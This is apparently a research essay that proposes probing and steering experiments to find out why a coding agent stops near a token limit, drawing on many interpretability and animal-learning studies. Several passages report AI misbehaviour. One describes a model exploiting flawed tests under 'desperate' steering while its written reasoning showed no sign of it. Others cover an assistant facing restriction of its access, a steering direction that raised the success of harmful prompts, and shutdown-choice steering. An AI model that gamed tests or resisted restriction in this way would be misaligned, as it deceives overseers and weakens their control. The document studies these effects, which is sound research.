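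*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*) / √(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²))

where Φ turns its input into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.25, the model should choose the better one about 92% of the time. Linear probes could predict these utilities from hidden states, and did so more accurately in larger models.

For a stopping test, the outcomes could describe finished runs, like the 95,000-token and 120,000-token runs compared earlier. Varying the tokens used and the tests passed separately would show how much the model penalises an overrun. The chance of a halt shouldn't affect the answers, because both runs have already finished. The main doubt is whether an answer about a described run reflects what drives the agent's behaviour during a real one. A model might have learned to answer that budgets matter without taking them into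 account as it works. That doubt would be weaker if the probe also predicted when the agent overran an unenforced limit.

Researchers should also test the value probe by telling the agent that the cut-off is strict. This should raise the halt forecast but leave the value if not halted unchanged. If the value reading falls, the probe has picked up some of the forecast, as Li and colleagues' results suggest it might. A second test is to move the limit from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens while keeping the remaining work the same. This should raise the reading in an agent with a stopping preference, but a probe that reads only task return would show no change. Testing the probe on trained agents with a known preference for or against overrunning could confirm that it gets the sign right.

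Training examples also need to rule out shortcuts. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) taught models when to stop gathering information, and warned that a model might learn to stop whenever a conversation is long. They therefore built pairs of medical conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. In one conversation the doctor has enough information for a diagnosis, and in the other it is better to continue. A probe for the value of continuing could be trained on pairs of coding runs with the same length and countdown, where only one run still has a bug worth fixing.

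Even with good labels, a flexible probe may succeed by memorising its examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, where any success comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 55% on random ones has a selectivity of 35 percentage points. If it scored 85% on random labels, the 90% would mean little.

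In the coding experiment, the researcher could give each repair task a random value, reuse it at every point in every run of that task, and train a probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds on new runs of the same tasks, it has learned to recognise tasks. A probe trained on the real values might do the same, and appear to read the value of continuing when it has only memorised which tasks usually benefit from more work. Testing the real probe on tasks it has never seen would guard against this error. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on one language task, which is a reason to begin with a linear probe.

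A low selectivity score can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective. But control accuracy dropped sharply on a model with random weights, so part of that score came from information in the trained model's hidden states, not from the probe. A stopping study should therefore also report results for a randomly initialised copy of the agent's model. If a probe reads the halt forecast equally well from that copy, it is probably picking up the words of the prompt, since even an untrained network carries information about its input.

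## Changing the represented budget while the halt forecast stays fixed

A probe that passes all these checks shows what the coding agent represents as it wraps up, but not which representation made it wrap up. To test that, an experimenter has to change one representation, hold the other fixed, and see whether the agent still wraps up. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a model's representations of its remaining budget and its halt forecast. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have carried out parts of it on other tasks.

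### Two paths from the budget to the decision

A low budget can make the agent stop in two ways. It can raise the halt forecast, which leads the agent to wrap up before the cut-off. It can also affect the decision independently of the forecast, as it does in an agent with a stopping preference. Instructions and learned stopping rules can produce this second effect too. If changing the budget still affected stopping while the forecast stayed fixed, that would show that the agent doesn't stop only because it predicts a halt, but it wouldn't prove that it has a stopping preference.

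Statisticians use the term "controlled direct effect" for the effect of a cause when an intermediate step stays at a chosen level. Write *b* for the represented budget and *h* for the halt forecast. With the forecast at a level *h*₀, the controlled direct effect of a low budget is

P(stop, with *b* set low and *h* set to *h*₀) − P(stop, with *b* set high and *h* set to *h*₀)

"Set" means the experimenter imposes the value inside the model. Comparing runs that happen to have the same forecast gives weaker evidence, because a run with little budget left is usually also a long run, and the agent may just be stuck.

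Suppose that reducing the represented budget from 80,000 tokens to 5,000 raises the probability of stopping from 5% to 85%. When the experimenter keeps the halt forecast at 0.05, the same reduction raises it only from 5% to 25%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points, and the other 60 appear only when the forecast can rise.

### Four combinations of budget and forecast

We can predict what different agents would do from the stopping formula, (1 − *h*)(*G* − *c*) − *hL*. As before, *G* is the gain from more work, *c* the penalty for overrunning and *L* the loss from a cut-off, and here *h* is the chance of a cut-off during the next piece of work. That work takes 8,000 tokens, which would overrun a budget of 5,000 but not one of 80,000, so *c* applies only when the represented budget is low. The forecast can also be high when the budget is high, for example when an operator is about to restart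 the server.

The table gives the value of continuing when *G* is 5, the low forecast is 0.05 and the high forecast is 0.9. An agent stops when the value is negative.

| Agent | Low budget, low forecast | Low budget, high forecast | High budget, low forecast | High budget, high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure forecaster (*c* = 0, *L* = 2) | 4.65 | −1.30 | 4.65 | −1.30 |
| Pure stopping preference (*c* = 6.3, *L* = 0) | −1.24 | −0.13 | 4.75 | 0.50 |
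| Stopping preference with something to lose (*c* = 6.3, *L* = 2) | −1.34 | −1.93 | 4.65 | −1.30 |
| Weaker preference with something to lose (*c* = 3.5, *L* = 2) | 1.33 | −1.65 | 4.65 | −1.30 |

The pure forecaster stops whenever the forecast is high, and the agent with a pure stopping preference stops whenever the budget is low. Real agents are more likely to resemble the last two, because an agent that wants to stay within its limit usually also dislikes losing a half-finished edit.

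With a high budget, raising the halt forecast alone lowers the value of continuing from 4.65 to −1.30 in the pure forecaster and in both agents that combine a preference with something to lose, so all three stop. This shows that they would lose something if cut off, but it doesn't show whether they also object to overrunning the budget.

Lowering the budget while the forecast stays low is much more informative. The value of continuing then falls by (1 − *h*)*c*, which is 0 for the forecaster and about 6 for an agent with *c* = 6.3. If the forecast were held at 0.9, that agent's drop would be only 0.63, because an agent that expects a halt has little chance of overrunning the budget anyway. The test therefore works best on runs where the agent starts out expecting no halt.

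The agent with the weaker preference continues in both low-forecast conditions, even though the low budget lowers the value of continuing by 3.3. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent stopped would mistake it for a forecaster. Recording the probability of stopping could reveal the difference, because that probability may rise well before stopping becomes the agent's usual choice.

### Steering the budget and restoring the forecast

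The experimenter first needs runs in which budget and enforcement vary independently. If strict enforcement always came with a small budget, a direction fitted to one would also capture the other. The runs use the same two-by-two design as the prompt experiment, with either 5,000 or 80,000 tokens left on the same half-finished repair job.

The budget and forecast directions may overlap even with independent data. Suppose each has length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Pushing one unit along the budget direction then also moves the forecast reading by 0.6. Subtracting the overlap from the budget direction leaves a vector of length 0.8, and pushing along it doesn't change the forecast reading at that layer. Later layers can still compute a new forecast from the altered budget, so the experimenter has to block that computation too.

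Let *a* be the activity at one token and one layer, and let μ(80,000) and μ(5,000) be the average activity in runs with those amounts left. To make a run with 80,000 tokens left look nearly exhausted, the experimenter replaces *a* with

*a* − μ(80,000) + μ(5,000)

This uses the natural difference between the two kinds of run instead of a probe's weights, which often have little effect on behaviour. At each later layer, the experimenter then restores the forecast by activation patching. If *u* is the forecast direction, with length 1, and *a*₀ is the activity saved from the same run without steering, the patched activity is

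*a* + (*u·a*₀ − *u·a*)*u*

The patch changes only the part of the activity that lies along *u*. If steering raises the reading from 0.2 to 0.9, the patch lowers it by 0.7. Before the agent writes anything, the experimenter should measure its probability of stopping, because a written remark such as "I may be cut off soon" would reintroduce the forecast through the text.

Patching makes the reading along *u* match the original, so this reading can't confirm that the forecast stayed fixed. A second forecast probe, trained on different evidence such as logs of runs that ended abruptly, would be a better check. The agent's precautions provide another check, since an agent that starts saving a note after every edit may still be forecasting a halt that neither probe detects.

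Next, the experimenter sets the represented budget to 60,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 5,000 tokens in turn. If the next step costs 8,000 tokens, a preference about overrunning should matter most once the represented budget falls below that amount. If the probability of stopping simply rises with the size of the intervention, that would look more like general disruption. The experimenter should also check that the agent can still write working code.

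A random push of the same size shows how much any disturbance affects stopping. In the grid study by Okcu and colleagues, targeted steering did no better than a random push. Their probe for how settled a decision was had a rank correlation of 0.771, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.644. Length is an obvious confound for a budget direction too. To test for this, the experimenter can shuffle the budget labels among runs of similar length and fit a new direction to the shuffled labels. If the new direction works just as well, the original was probably tracking session length.

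Finally, the experimenter reverses the roles by raising the forecast and restoring the budget. If neither intervention changes stopping, the agent may use neither quantity, or the steering may have failed. Steering along a direction already known to make the model stop would help distinguish these cases, since it would show whether steering can work at that point in the network.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts toward a limit

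The best-understood limit inside a language model is the width of a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text that wraps at a fixed width. The text doesn't state the width, so the model must infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, it predicts the breaks with high probability at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

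In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the text wraps at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. When the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model writes it on the same line.

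Deciding whether the next word fits on a line resembles the coding agent's decision at a token limit. The characters already on the line correspond to the tokens used, the line width to the total budget, and the length of the next word to the tokens the next step needs.

The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. It represents this count along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace of its activations, where similar counts lie close together. A linear probe still explains 98.5% of the variance in the count, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line. This is a reason to steer with the average activations for each budget instead of a single direction.

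At each line break, the model also represents the width of the line just ended. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, compare this width with the current count. Each head involved responds most strongly at a particular distance from the edge. One of them gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but several together give a precise estimate.

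Near the end of the network, the model represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real text, a classifier using this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's character count without changing the text. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activity for a count of 42 and added the average for another count, at three early layers and the last two tokens. They set the edited counts on those two tokens six characters apart to keep them consistent. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the model's representation of the remaining space also worked. When they erased the count,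 predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

These experiments carry out the first half of the proposed stopping test. They change the model's representation of the space left on a line, and its decision to break the line changes too. The second half has no counterpart here because nothing outside the model cuts off a line that runs too long. The model learned line breaking from text that already contained line breaks. The experiments therefore show that a represented limit can control an action without a halt forecast, but not that the model prefers short lines.

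Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They were looking for mixtures of position and width, but the model represented the two separately, and represented the width only at line breaks. They got further with an automated method that breaks a model's activity into many recurring patterns, called features. A coding agent may likewise represent the tokens used and the total budget separately, perhaps only where the countdown appears. An experimenter who looked for "tokens remaining" at the end of the prompt could miss both.

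The model's count is also easy to disturb. In listings of code changes, the string "@@" marks where a section begins, and some of the heads that count characters attend to it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line width stayed the same. Of the 180 two-character strings Gurnee and colleagues tried, most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones used in code, had a large effect. A coding session contains many such strings, so a coding agent's represented budget might be wrong even when its countdown is accurate.

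### Line breaking in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Google's Gemma-2-9B predicted a line break in the right place 77.9% of the time, Qwen3-8B 62.5%, and the older GPT-2 models 12% to 20%. Pythia-410m reached 63.8%, well above the much larger GPT-2-XL, so size wasn't the main reason for the gap. T-Tech suspects that training data made the difference.

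Linear probes could read the position in the line from most of the stronger models. They explained up to 87% of its variation in Gemma-2-9B but at most 36% in GPT-2. Averaged over many examples, the counts again formed an ordered curve. The signal was usually clearest a few layers later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an experimenter can't assume that the right layer in one model will be right in another.

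T-Tech didn't intervene on the count, so its results don't show that these models use it. The line width was also fixed. When every line wraps at 150 characters, a count of 140 always means about 10 characters remaining, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Similarly, if every coding run had a budget of 100,000 tokens, a probe couldn't separate tokens used from tokens remaining.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B to move the model's internal counts toward an idealised helix, without telling it where the line breaks belonged. On lines of up to 300 characters, the model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

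The improvement suggests that the count matters for the decision, but the training may also have changed other things. Todd and colleagues investigated this with questions such as "What month is four months after June?". The same kind of training raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3% and arranged the internal numbers more regularly. Copying only those rearranged numbers into the original model raised its accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

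Similarly, patching only what a budget probe reads could leave a coding agent's behaviour unchanged even if the agent does use its budget.

### Edits that later layers undo

Steering the represented budget may also have only a temporary effect. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over a series of steps. The models it tested, LLaDA and Dream, receive no direct information about how far along they are, but probes at every layer could decode the fraction of positions already filled.

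Rulli and colleagues divided the process into 100 stages and averaged the model's activity at each. They steered the model by subtracting the average for its current stage and adding the average for another. Near the end of the network, steering toward a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and steering toward an earlier stage made it less confident. The further they steered it, the more its predictions changed.

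They compared this with random vectors of the same size, which produced no consistent trend in confidence and changed the predictions only about half as much. As another control, they split the steering vector in two. The part in the two main dimensions of the time signal had nearly the same effect as the whole vector, while the remainder, scaled up to the same size, had no coherent effect. A budget experiment could use the same comparison to show that its effect comes from the budget rather than something else in the average difference.

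Steering in early layers had little more effect than random steering. When Rulli and colleagues changed the time signal at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probes' readings drifted back toward the original values in later layers, except when the target was extreme. The model could presumably recompute its progress because the blanks were still in its input.

A coding agent could likewise recover its original budget from a countdown in its prompt that still reads 80,000. The experimenter should measure the represented budget again just before the decision, and steer at several layers if it has drifted back. Otherwise, a failed edit could look like evidence that the limit doesn't affect the agent's decision. The halt forecast needs the same repeated checks, because later layers could change it after the experimenter has restored it.

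These experiments changed how confident the models were, but Rulli and colleagues didn't test whether an altered sense of time would make a model finish sooner.

### Directions that change when a model stops

Two studies deal more directly with stopping. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write in its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error was about 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A probe trained on shuffled labels did almost as badly as guessing the median.

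In another model, Qwen3-4B, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by about 73 on average when the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider. At comparable positions without that word, it fell by 0.7. The probe may have been responding partly to the word itself.

Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activity at one layer made its answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. But this direction tracks how much the model will write, not how much a limit allows. Merzouk and colleagues excluded answers that reached the maximum length, so they never trained the probe on an answer that an outside cut-off had ended.

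For a coding agent, we therefore need to separate three quantities: the budget it has left, its forecast of being halted, and how much more it expects to write. An agent with 80,000 tokens left that expects no cut-off may still expect to write only a 200-token note because it has decided to finish. A direction fitted to runs that stop near their limits could easily capture this short expected length along with the low budget. Steering with that direction would then make the agent stop by imposing the decision to finish, regardless of how the budget normally affects stopping.

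*The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) reports the closest test of stopping. The test uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often keeps reasoning long after it could give the right answer to a mathematics problem. In each correct run, Jayabahu and Adeleke found the point where the model's probability for the start of the right answer rose above 0.9 and stayed there. They subtracted the average activity before that point from the average after it and called the resulting direction the halt vector.

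Steering along this direction at layer 18 shortened the model's reasoning, with a correlation of −0.82 between steering strength and length. Moderate steering made the reasoning 31% shorter but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. At an earlier layer, positive steering made the model finish almost immediately, and negative steering prevented it from finishing.

For comparison, the researchers rebuilt a direction from *The Value Axis* (2026), which concerns whether a language model represents itself as being on the right track. Steering along that direction in the earlier layer had almost no effect on length (correlation +0.09). They also trained the model to reproduce the effect of steering without any intervention during the run. On a set of competition problems, this training shortened reasoning by 24% with the halt vector and by 2% with the value direction, and lengthened it by 3% with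 a random direction.

The experiment doesn't rule out a role for value in stopping. The value direction came from a guessing game, and being on the right track is different from wanting to stay within a limit. The halt vector doesn't show why the model stops, either. It separates late reasoning from early reasoning, so, as Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge, it unsurprisingly pushes the model toward what it does at the end. The experiment neither varied a represented budget nor held a halt forecast fixed.

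The halt vector would still be useful in such an experiment because it is already known to change stopping. But when Jayabahu and Adeleke trained the model only to score highly along that vector, they unintentionally shifted its other activity too, and in the worst case its reasoning became 43% longer. Training worked once they also kept the rest of the activity close to its normal values. An experimenter who restores a halt forecast should therefore check that the patch doesn't change other activity.

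### Steering preferences between options

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used steering to change the stated preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had wrapped up too early for Cognition. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting directions represent emotion concepts, and the researchers stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

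They then asked the model to choose between paired activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that evoked the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

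To test whether these directions affected the choices, the researchers steered only the tokens that described half of the activities. "Blissful" steering raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" steering lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an option that had won half of its comparisons would win about 77% with blissful steering and 15% with hostile steering.

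Steering the words of one option, instead of the whole prompt, is useful in a stopping test. An experimenter could describe two completed runs, one that stayed within its limit and one that went over, and steer only the second description. But a shift in the model's choice would show only that steering can create a preference, not that the model already had one about limits. The steering might also change what the model believes the option involves.

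The study also reports one coding session in which the model's reasoning included a statement that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, the "desperate" direction became more active and the "happy" direction less active. This is a single excerpt with no comparison run, so we can't tell whether the activity changed in response to the token budget, the unfinished work or the prospect of a cut-off.

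Activity along the "desperate" direction also rose in a test where an early version of the model, acting as a company's assistant, learned that an executive would restrict its access within minutes. The direction therefore responds to impending restrictions as well as to scarce tokens, so a high reading near a limit is consistent with either a stopping preference or a halt forecast. Measuring it under all four combinations of budget and forecast would show whether it changes with the budget or with the forecast.

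This activity could affect how an agent finishes as well as when. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model sometimes wrote code that exploited flaws in the tests. It did this about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered toward it. In one example, its written reasoning showed no sign of the change. If a low budget activates the same direction, steering the budget might make a coding agent take shortcuts instead of stopping, and a count of early stops would miss the effect.

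### Separating instructions from trained preferences

An effect that bypasses the halt forecast may come from an instruction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for this inside a model. It compares the values that several open models express on their own with the values that a prompt tells them to prioritise, using ten broad human values, including security and achievement.

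For each value, they took the model's average activity on answers that expressed it and subtracted the average on answers that didn't. They did this once without instructions about values, which gave an unprompted direction, and once with such instructions, which gave a prompted one. The two directions partly overlapped, and steering along either made the model express the value more strongly. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, steering raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by an average of 1.74 points along the unprompted direction and 2.21 along the prompted one.

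Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. The effect of the unprompted direction fell to 0.47, while that of the prompted one fell only to 1.62. This suggests that a prompt adds something beyond what the model already has. But when the model answered in its own words instead, what remained of the two directions had nearly equal effects, of 0.48 and 0.52 on a ten-point scale.

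The extra part of the prompted directions was similar across all ten values, so Han and colleagues suspected that it reflected compliance with instructions in general. They steered the model along it while prompting the model to answer harmful requests. On one benchmark, the success rate of these prompts rose from 27.0% to 89.0%.

An experimenter could fit one budget direction to runs where the coding agent's budget is only mentioned and another to runs where the agent is told to stay within it. Removing the general compliance direction from both would show how much of the budget's effect depends on compliance. If the effect disappeared, an instruction would be the likely cause. If some of it survived, either a stopping preference or a learned stopping rule could explain it.

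### A direction built from the choice itself

The most direct way to make a model choose to stop is to calculate which internal change would favour that answer. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, did this for a very small model. In each scenario, the model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts a shutdown. Davaripour calculated how a small change to each number in the hidden state would affect the KEEP score minus the STOP score, then averaged the results over 24 scenarios to get the steering direction.

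The procedure tried up to five strengths and accepted the smallest one that changed the answer from KEEP to STOP. It also required most of the model's probability to stay on the two valid answers, to guard against interventions that merely confuse the model. Each scenario appeared twice, with the answers in both orders. The procedure changed the answer in 2 of 39 validation cases and 2 of 84 final test cases, counting only cases where a detector had flagged a shutdown scenario and the model preferred KEEP.

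In all four cases, the model already chose STOP when the answers appeared in the other order, so steering seems to have changed choices that were nearly balanced. No decisions changed in scenarios without a shutdown. Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would give another method the same number of attempts, since trying several steering strengths raises the chance of finding one that works.

Even a much larger effect wouldn't reveal why the model chose STOP. Suppose the score for KEEP minus the score for STOP equals three times the value of continuing minus twice the halt forecast. The direction that lowers this difference most efficiently both reduces the value and raises the forecast, because it changes the choice through whatever reasons influence it. Davaripour uses KEEP and STOP only as labels for behaviour and makes no claim about motives.

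An experimenter can keep the decision to stop out of a budget direction by building the direction from runs in which the agent makes the same choice. For example, they could compare runs in which the agent keeps working with 5,000 tokens left to runs in which it keeps working with 80,000. If adding the difference between them made the agent stop while its halt forecast stayed low, halt prediction alone would no longer explain the result.

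## Where internal evidence stops short

A learned stopping rule could also produce that result. An agent that followed a rule to stop when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain, with no goal behind it, would stop and continue in the same conditions as the agent with a pure stopping preference.

### Telling a preference from a habit

Psychologists who study animal learning have a similar problem. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food, or because training has tied pressing to the sight of the lever. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains the standard test, called outcome devaluation. After a rat has learned to press for food pellets, the experimenter gives it pellets in a separate session, then injects it with something that makes it ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers pellets, so the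 rat can't learn anything new about what pressing does. If it presses less than rats that had the pellets and the injection on separate days, it was pressing to get the pellets. If it keeps pressing for food it would now refuse, it is acting out of habit.

Another test, contingency degradation, changes what the action achieves. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the experimenter starts delivering food whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that was pressing to get food presses less. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, gave students a stronger version. During training, pressing a key in any given second earned coins with probability 0.6, and waiting earned nothing. During the test, the probability for pressing stayed the same, but waiting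 earned coins with probability 0.9. In the first experiment, with 50 students, the response rate fell from about 0.9 to below 0.4. It fell just as far after 24 two-minute blocks of training as after six, so extra practice hadn't made the responses habitual.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for AI agents. An experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. Both copies would then face the original choice without feedback.

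For a stopping preference, the outcome is a run that ends within its limit, which is hard to devalue. If the experimenter says that nobody cares about the limit any more, an agent that values staying within it for its own sake has no reason to change. It would keep stopping, and this would look like habit.

Changing what stopping achieves works better. The experimenter can leave the countdown at 5,000 and tell the agent that its next 8,000 tokens won't count toward the limit. The agent with the strong stopping preference normally values continuing at −1.3 if it expects no halt. Exempting the tokens removes the penalty for overrunning, so continuing is worth 5 and the agent keeps working, whereas a rule tied to the countdown would still make it stop.

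An agent with a stopping preference should also protect the limit in ways that training never rewarded. The table compares two agents that both stop at a low budget even though neither expects to be halted.

| Situation | Stopping preference | Learned rule tied to the countdown |
|---|---|---|
| The next 8,000 tokens don't count toward the limit, but the countdown still shows 5,000 | Works on | Wraps up |
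| A fixed charge will put the run over the limit even if the agent stops now | Works on, unless it minds large overruns more than small ones | Wraps up |
| Before starting, the agent can choose a full repair (120,000 tokens) or a partial one (80,000) | Chooses the partial repair | Chooses the full repair |
| A helper process can do more work, and its tokens count toward the limit but don't lower the countdown | Leaves the helper alone | Uses the helper |

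The choice between repairs is especially useful because the agent makes it with all 100,000 tokens remaining, when a rule about low countdowns would not apply. An offer of extra budget is harder to interpret. If the operators raise the limit to 150,000, an agent that wants to stay within its limit can accept the increase without acting against that goal. Declining would suggest a preference for using few tokens, which is a different goal.

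These tests provide little evidence if training already covered the situation being tested. The budget-trained agents described earlier made more outside calls per step when steps were scarce, so training on budgets can teach planning as well as stopping. An experimenter therefore needs to know what the agent was trained on.

*EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has already measured habits in language-model agents on other tasks, household jobs in a text simulation. It used 812 pairs of goals that called for different actions even though the agent's situation, history and available actions were the same. An agent trained to imitate successful runs chose correctly under both goals in only 19.5% of pairs. More than half of its errors were actions that suited the other goal.

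Linear probes on this agent's activity before it acted predicted the consequences of its actions almost perfectly, even where the same command led to different results, so the agent had information about what its actions would do. Training it to rank the same actions under several goals reduced habitual errors to 6.4% of decisions. An experimenter could build similar pairs for stopping by pausing a coding run with 5,000 tokens left and giving the agent either a goal that the limit constrains or one that it doesn't.

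A failed manipulation can make a goal-directed agent look habitual. In some studies of human habits, participants ate one food until they were full, yet many kept working for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) suspected that these people still wanted the food, so they used money instead and made the devalued outcome a loss. Far fewer participants then seemed habitual, and those who did were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Similarly, a coding agent told that its next 8,000 tokens won't count against its budget will keep stopping if it doesn't believe the message. The experimenter should check that the message changed the agent's estimate of its remaining budget before attributing the stopping to a rule.

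Agents can also be slow to drop an old goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents prompted to minimise emissions first and maximise profit later. Most of the tested models strayed from the current goal at times, both before and after the switch. An agent that keeps stopping after its instructions change may be pursuing an old goal instead of following a rule.

The experimenter also needs to know whether any reassuring message about budgets would restart work. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* has a useful control. On one day each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had earned by pressing, and on another day it drank its fill of a different flavour, so fullness alone couldn't explain a difference in pressing. Briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour. For a coding agent, the matching control would be a message that exempts tokens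 in another project.

Even a clear failure to respond does not prove a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023) point out in *Stimulus control of habits* that researchers have no established positive test for one. They have to rule out goal-directed control and also show that the stimulus controls the response. For a coding agent, showing stimulus control means changing the displayed countdown and checking that the stopping point moves with it. Schulz and Scheuber would also silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network. If the agent then kept its own count and still stayed within the limit, a rule tied to the countdown couldn't be responsible. This test only works if that pathway is separate from the ones that produce goal-directed behavior.

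An agent that responds to devaluation may not be planning either. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), it could instead have stored predictions of which situations follow which and combined them with the new values. Changing which actions lead to an overrun would test for this, because it would make some of the stored predictions wrong.

### When budget and forecast share one representation

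If every low budget in training ended in a halt, training put no pressure on the network to represent the two separately. The four-cell intervention can handle two overlapping directions, but it fails if the network has only one.

For example, let *x* be 1 when the budget is low and 0 when it is ample, and let *y* be 1 when the agent has reason to expect a halt and 0 when it doesn't. Out of 100 training runs, 50 have a low budget. The agent has reason to expect a halt in 45 of those and in 5 of the other 50, so the correlation between *x* and *y* is 0.8.

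Suppose a network stores two separate numbers, *x*, which is 1 when the budget is low and 0 when it is ample, and *y*, its forecast of being halted. The averages of (*x*, *y*) are (1, 0.9) in the low-budget runs and (0, 0.1) in the ample-budget runs. The difference is (1, 0.8), so an experimenter who steers along it to lower the represented budget also raises the forecast by 0.8. The experimenter can fix this with new test runs in which all four combinations of budget and forecast are equally common. The averages then become (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and the difference is (1, 0), so steering along it changes only the represented budget.

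Now suppose another network stores only the average of the two, *s* = (*x* + *y*)/2.

| Run | Network with two numbers | Network with one number |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget, halt expected | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Low budget, no halt expected | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Ample budget, halt expected | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Ample budget, no halt expected | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the second network, the two mixed cases have the same internal state. No probe of *s* can tell them apart, and any edit that makes the budget look lower also makes a halt look more likely. More test runs can't help, because *s* no longer contains the information that distinguishes the two cases. If the stopping decision depends on *s*, the question of whether the agent stops because of the budget or because of the forecast has no answer.

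A language model probably doesn't start out like this, because its original training text includes deadlines that nobody enforces and interruptions that have nothing to do with deadlines. Guo and colleagues could read the effects of household actions from a model that had never trained on their tasks, so useful distinctions can exist before an agent's specialised training begins. That training may still connect the stopping decision to a blend of budget and forecast. If so, the experimenter might find the two separately in earlier layers and work out how much each contributes.

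More varied training could also help. Developers could enforce the limit in a random half of low-budget runs and signal which half, so that an agent that ignores the signal earns less reward. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, give some evidence that varied training affects how a network combines changes. They trained networks to predict the motion of two colliding discs. The training data for some networks contained only ordinary trajectories. For others, it also included versions in which one disc's velocity changed along one axis, or along one or both axes.

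Networks with broader training had more additive internal responses, meaning that the change in activity when both velocities changed was closer to the sum of the changes for each alone. An experimenter needs something like this additivity to change a budget without changing a forecast. However, selective editing worked for only some quantities. A single velocity edit could set a network on the intended new trajectory for 12 steps, but position edits failed the specificity tests.

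Experiments on rats suggest that random enforcement might have a second benefit. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought at least one reward, but stayed goal-directed when only half the tones did. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. A neural network may not learn this way, but a developer could easily compare the two training schedules.

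Retraining produces a different agent, so a clear result about that agent doesn't show why the original one stopped.

### Edits that create unfamiliar states

The most informative condition in the four-cell test combines a low budget with a low forecast. In the example above, only 5 of the 100 training runs had this combination. If training had never included it, the edit would put the network in a state it had never reached, and the agent's next actions might be weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

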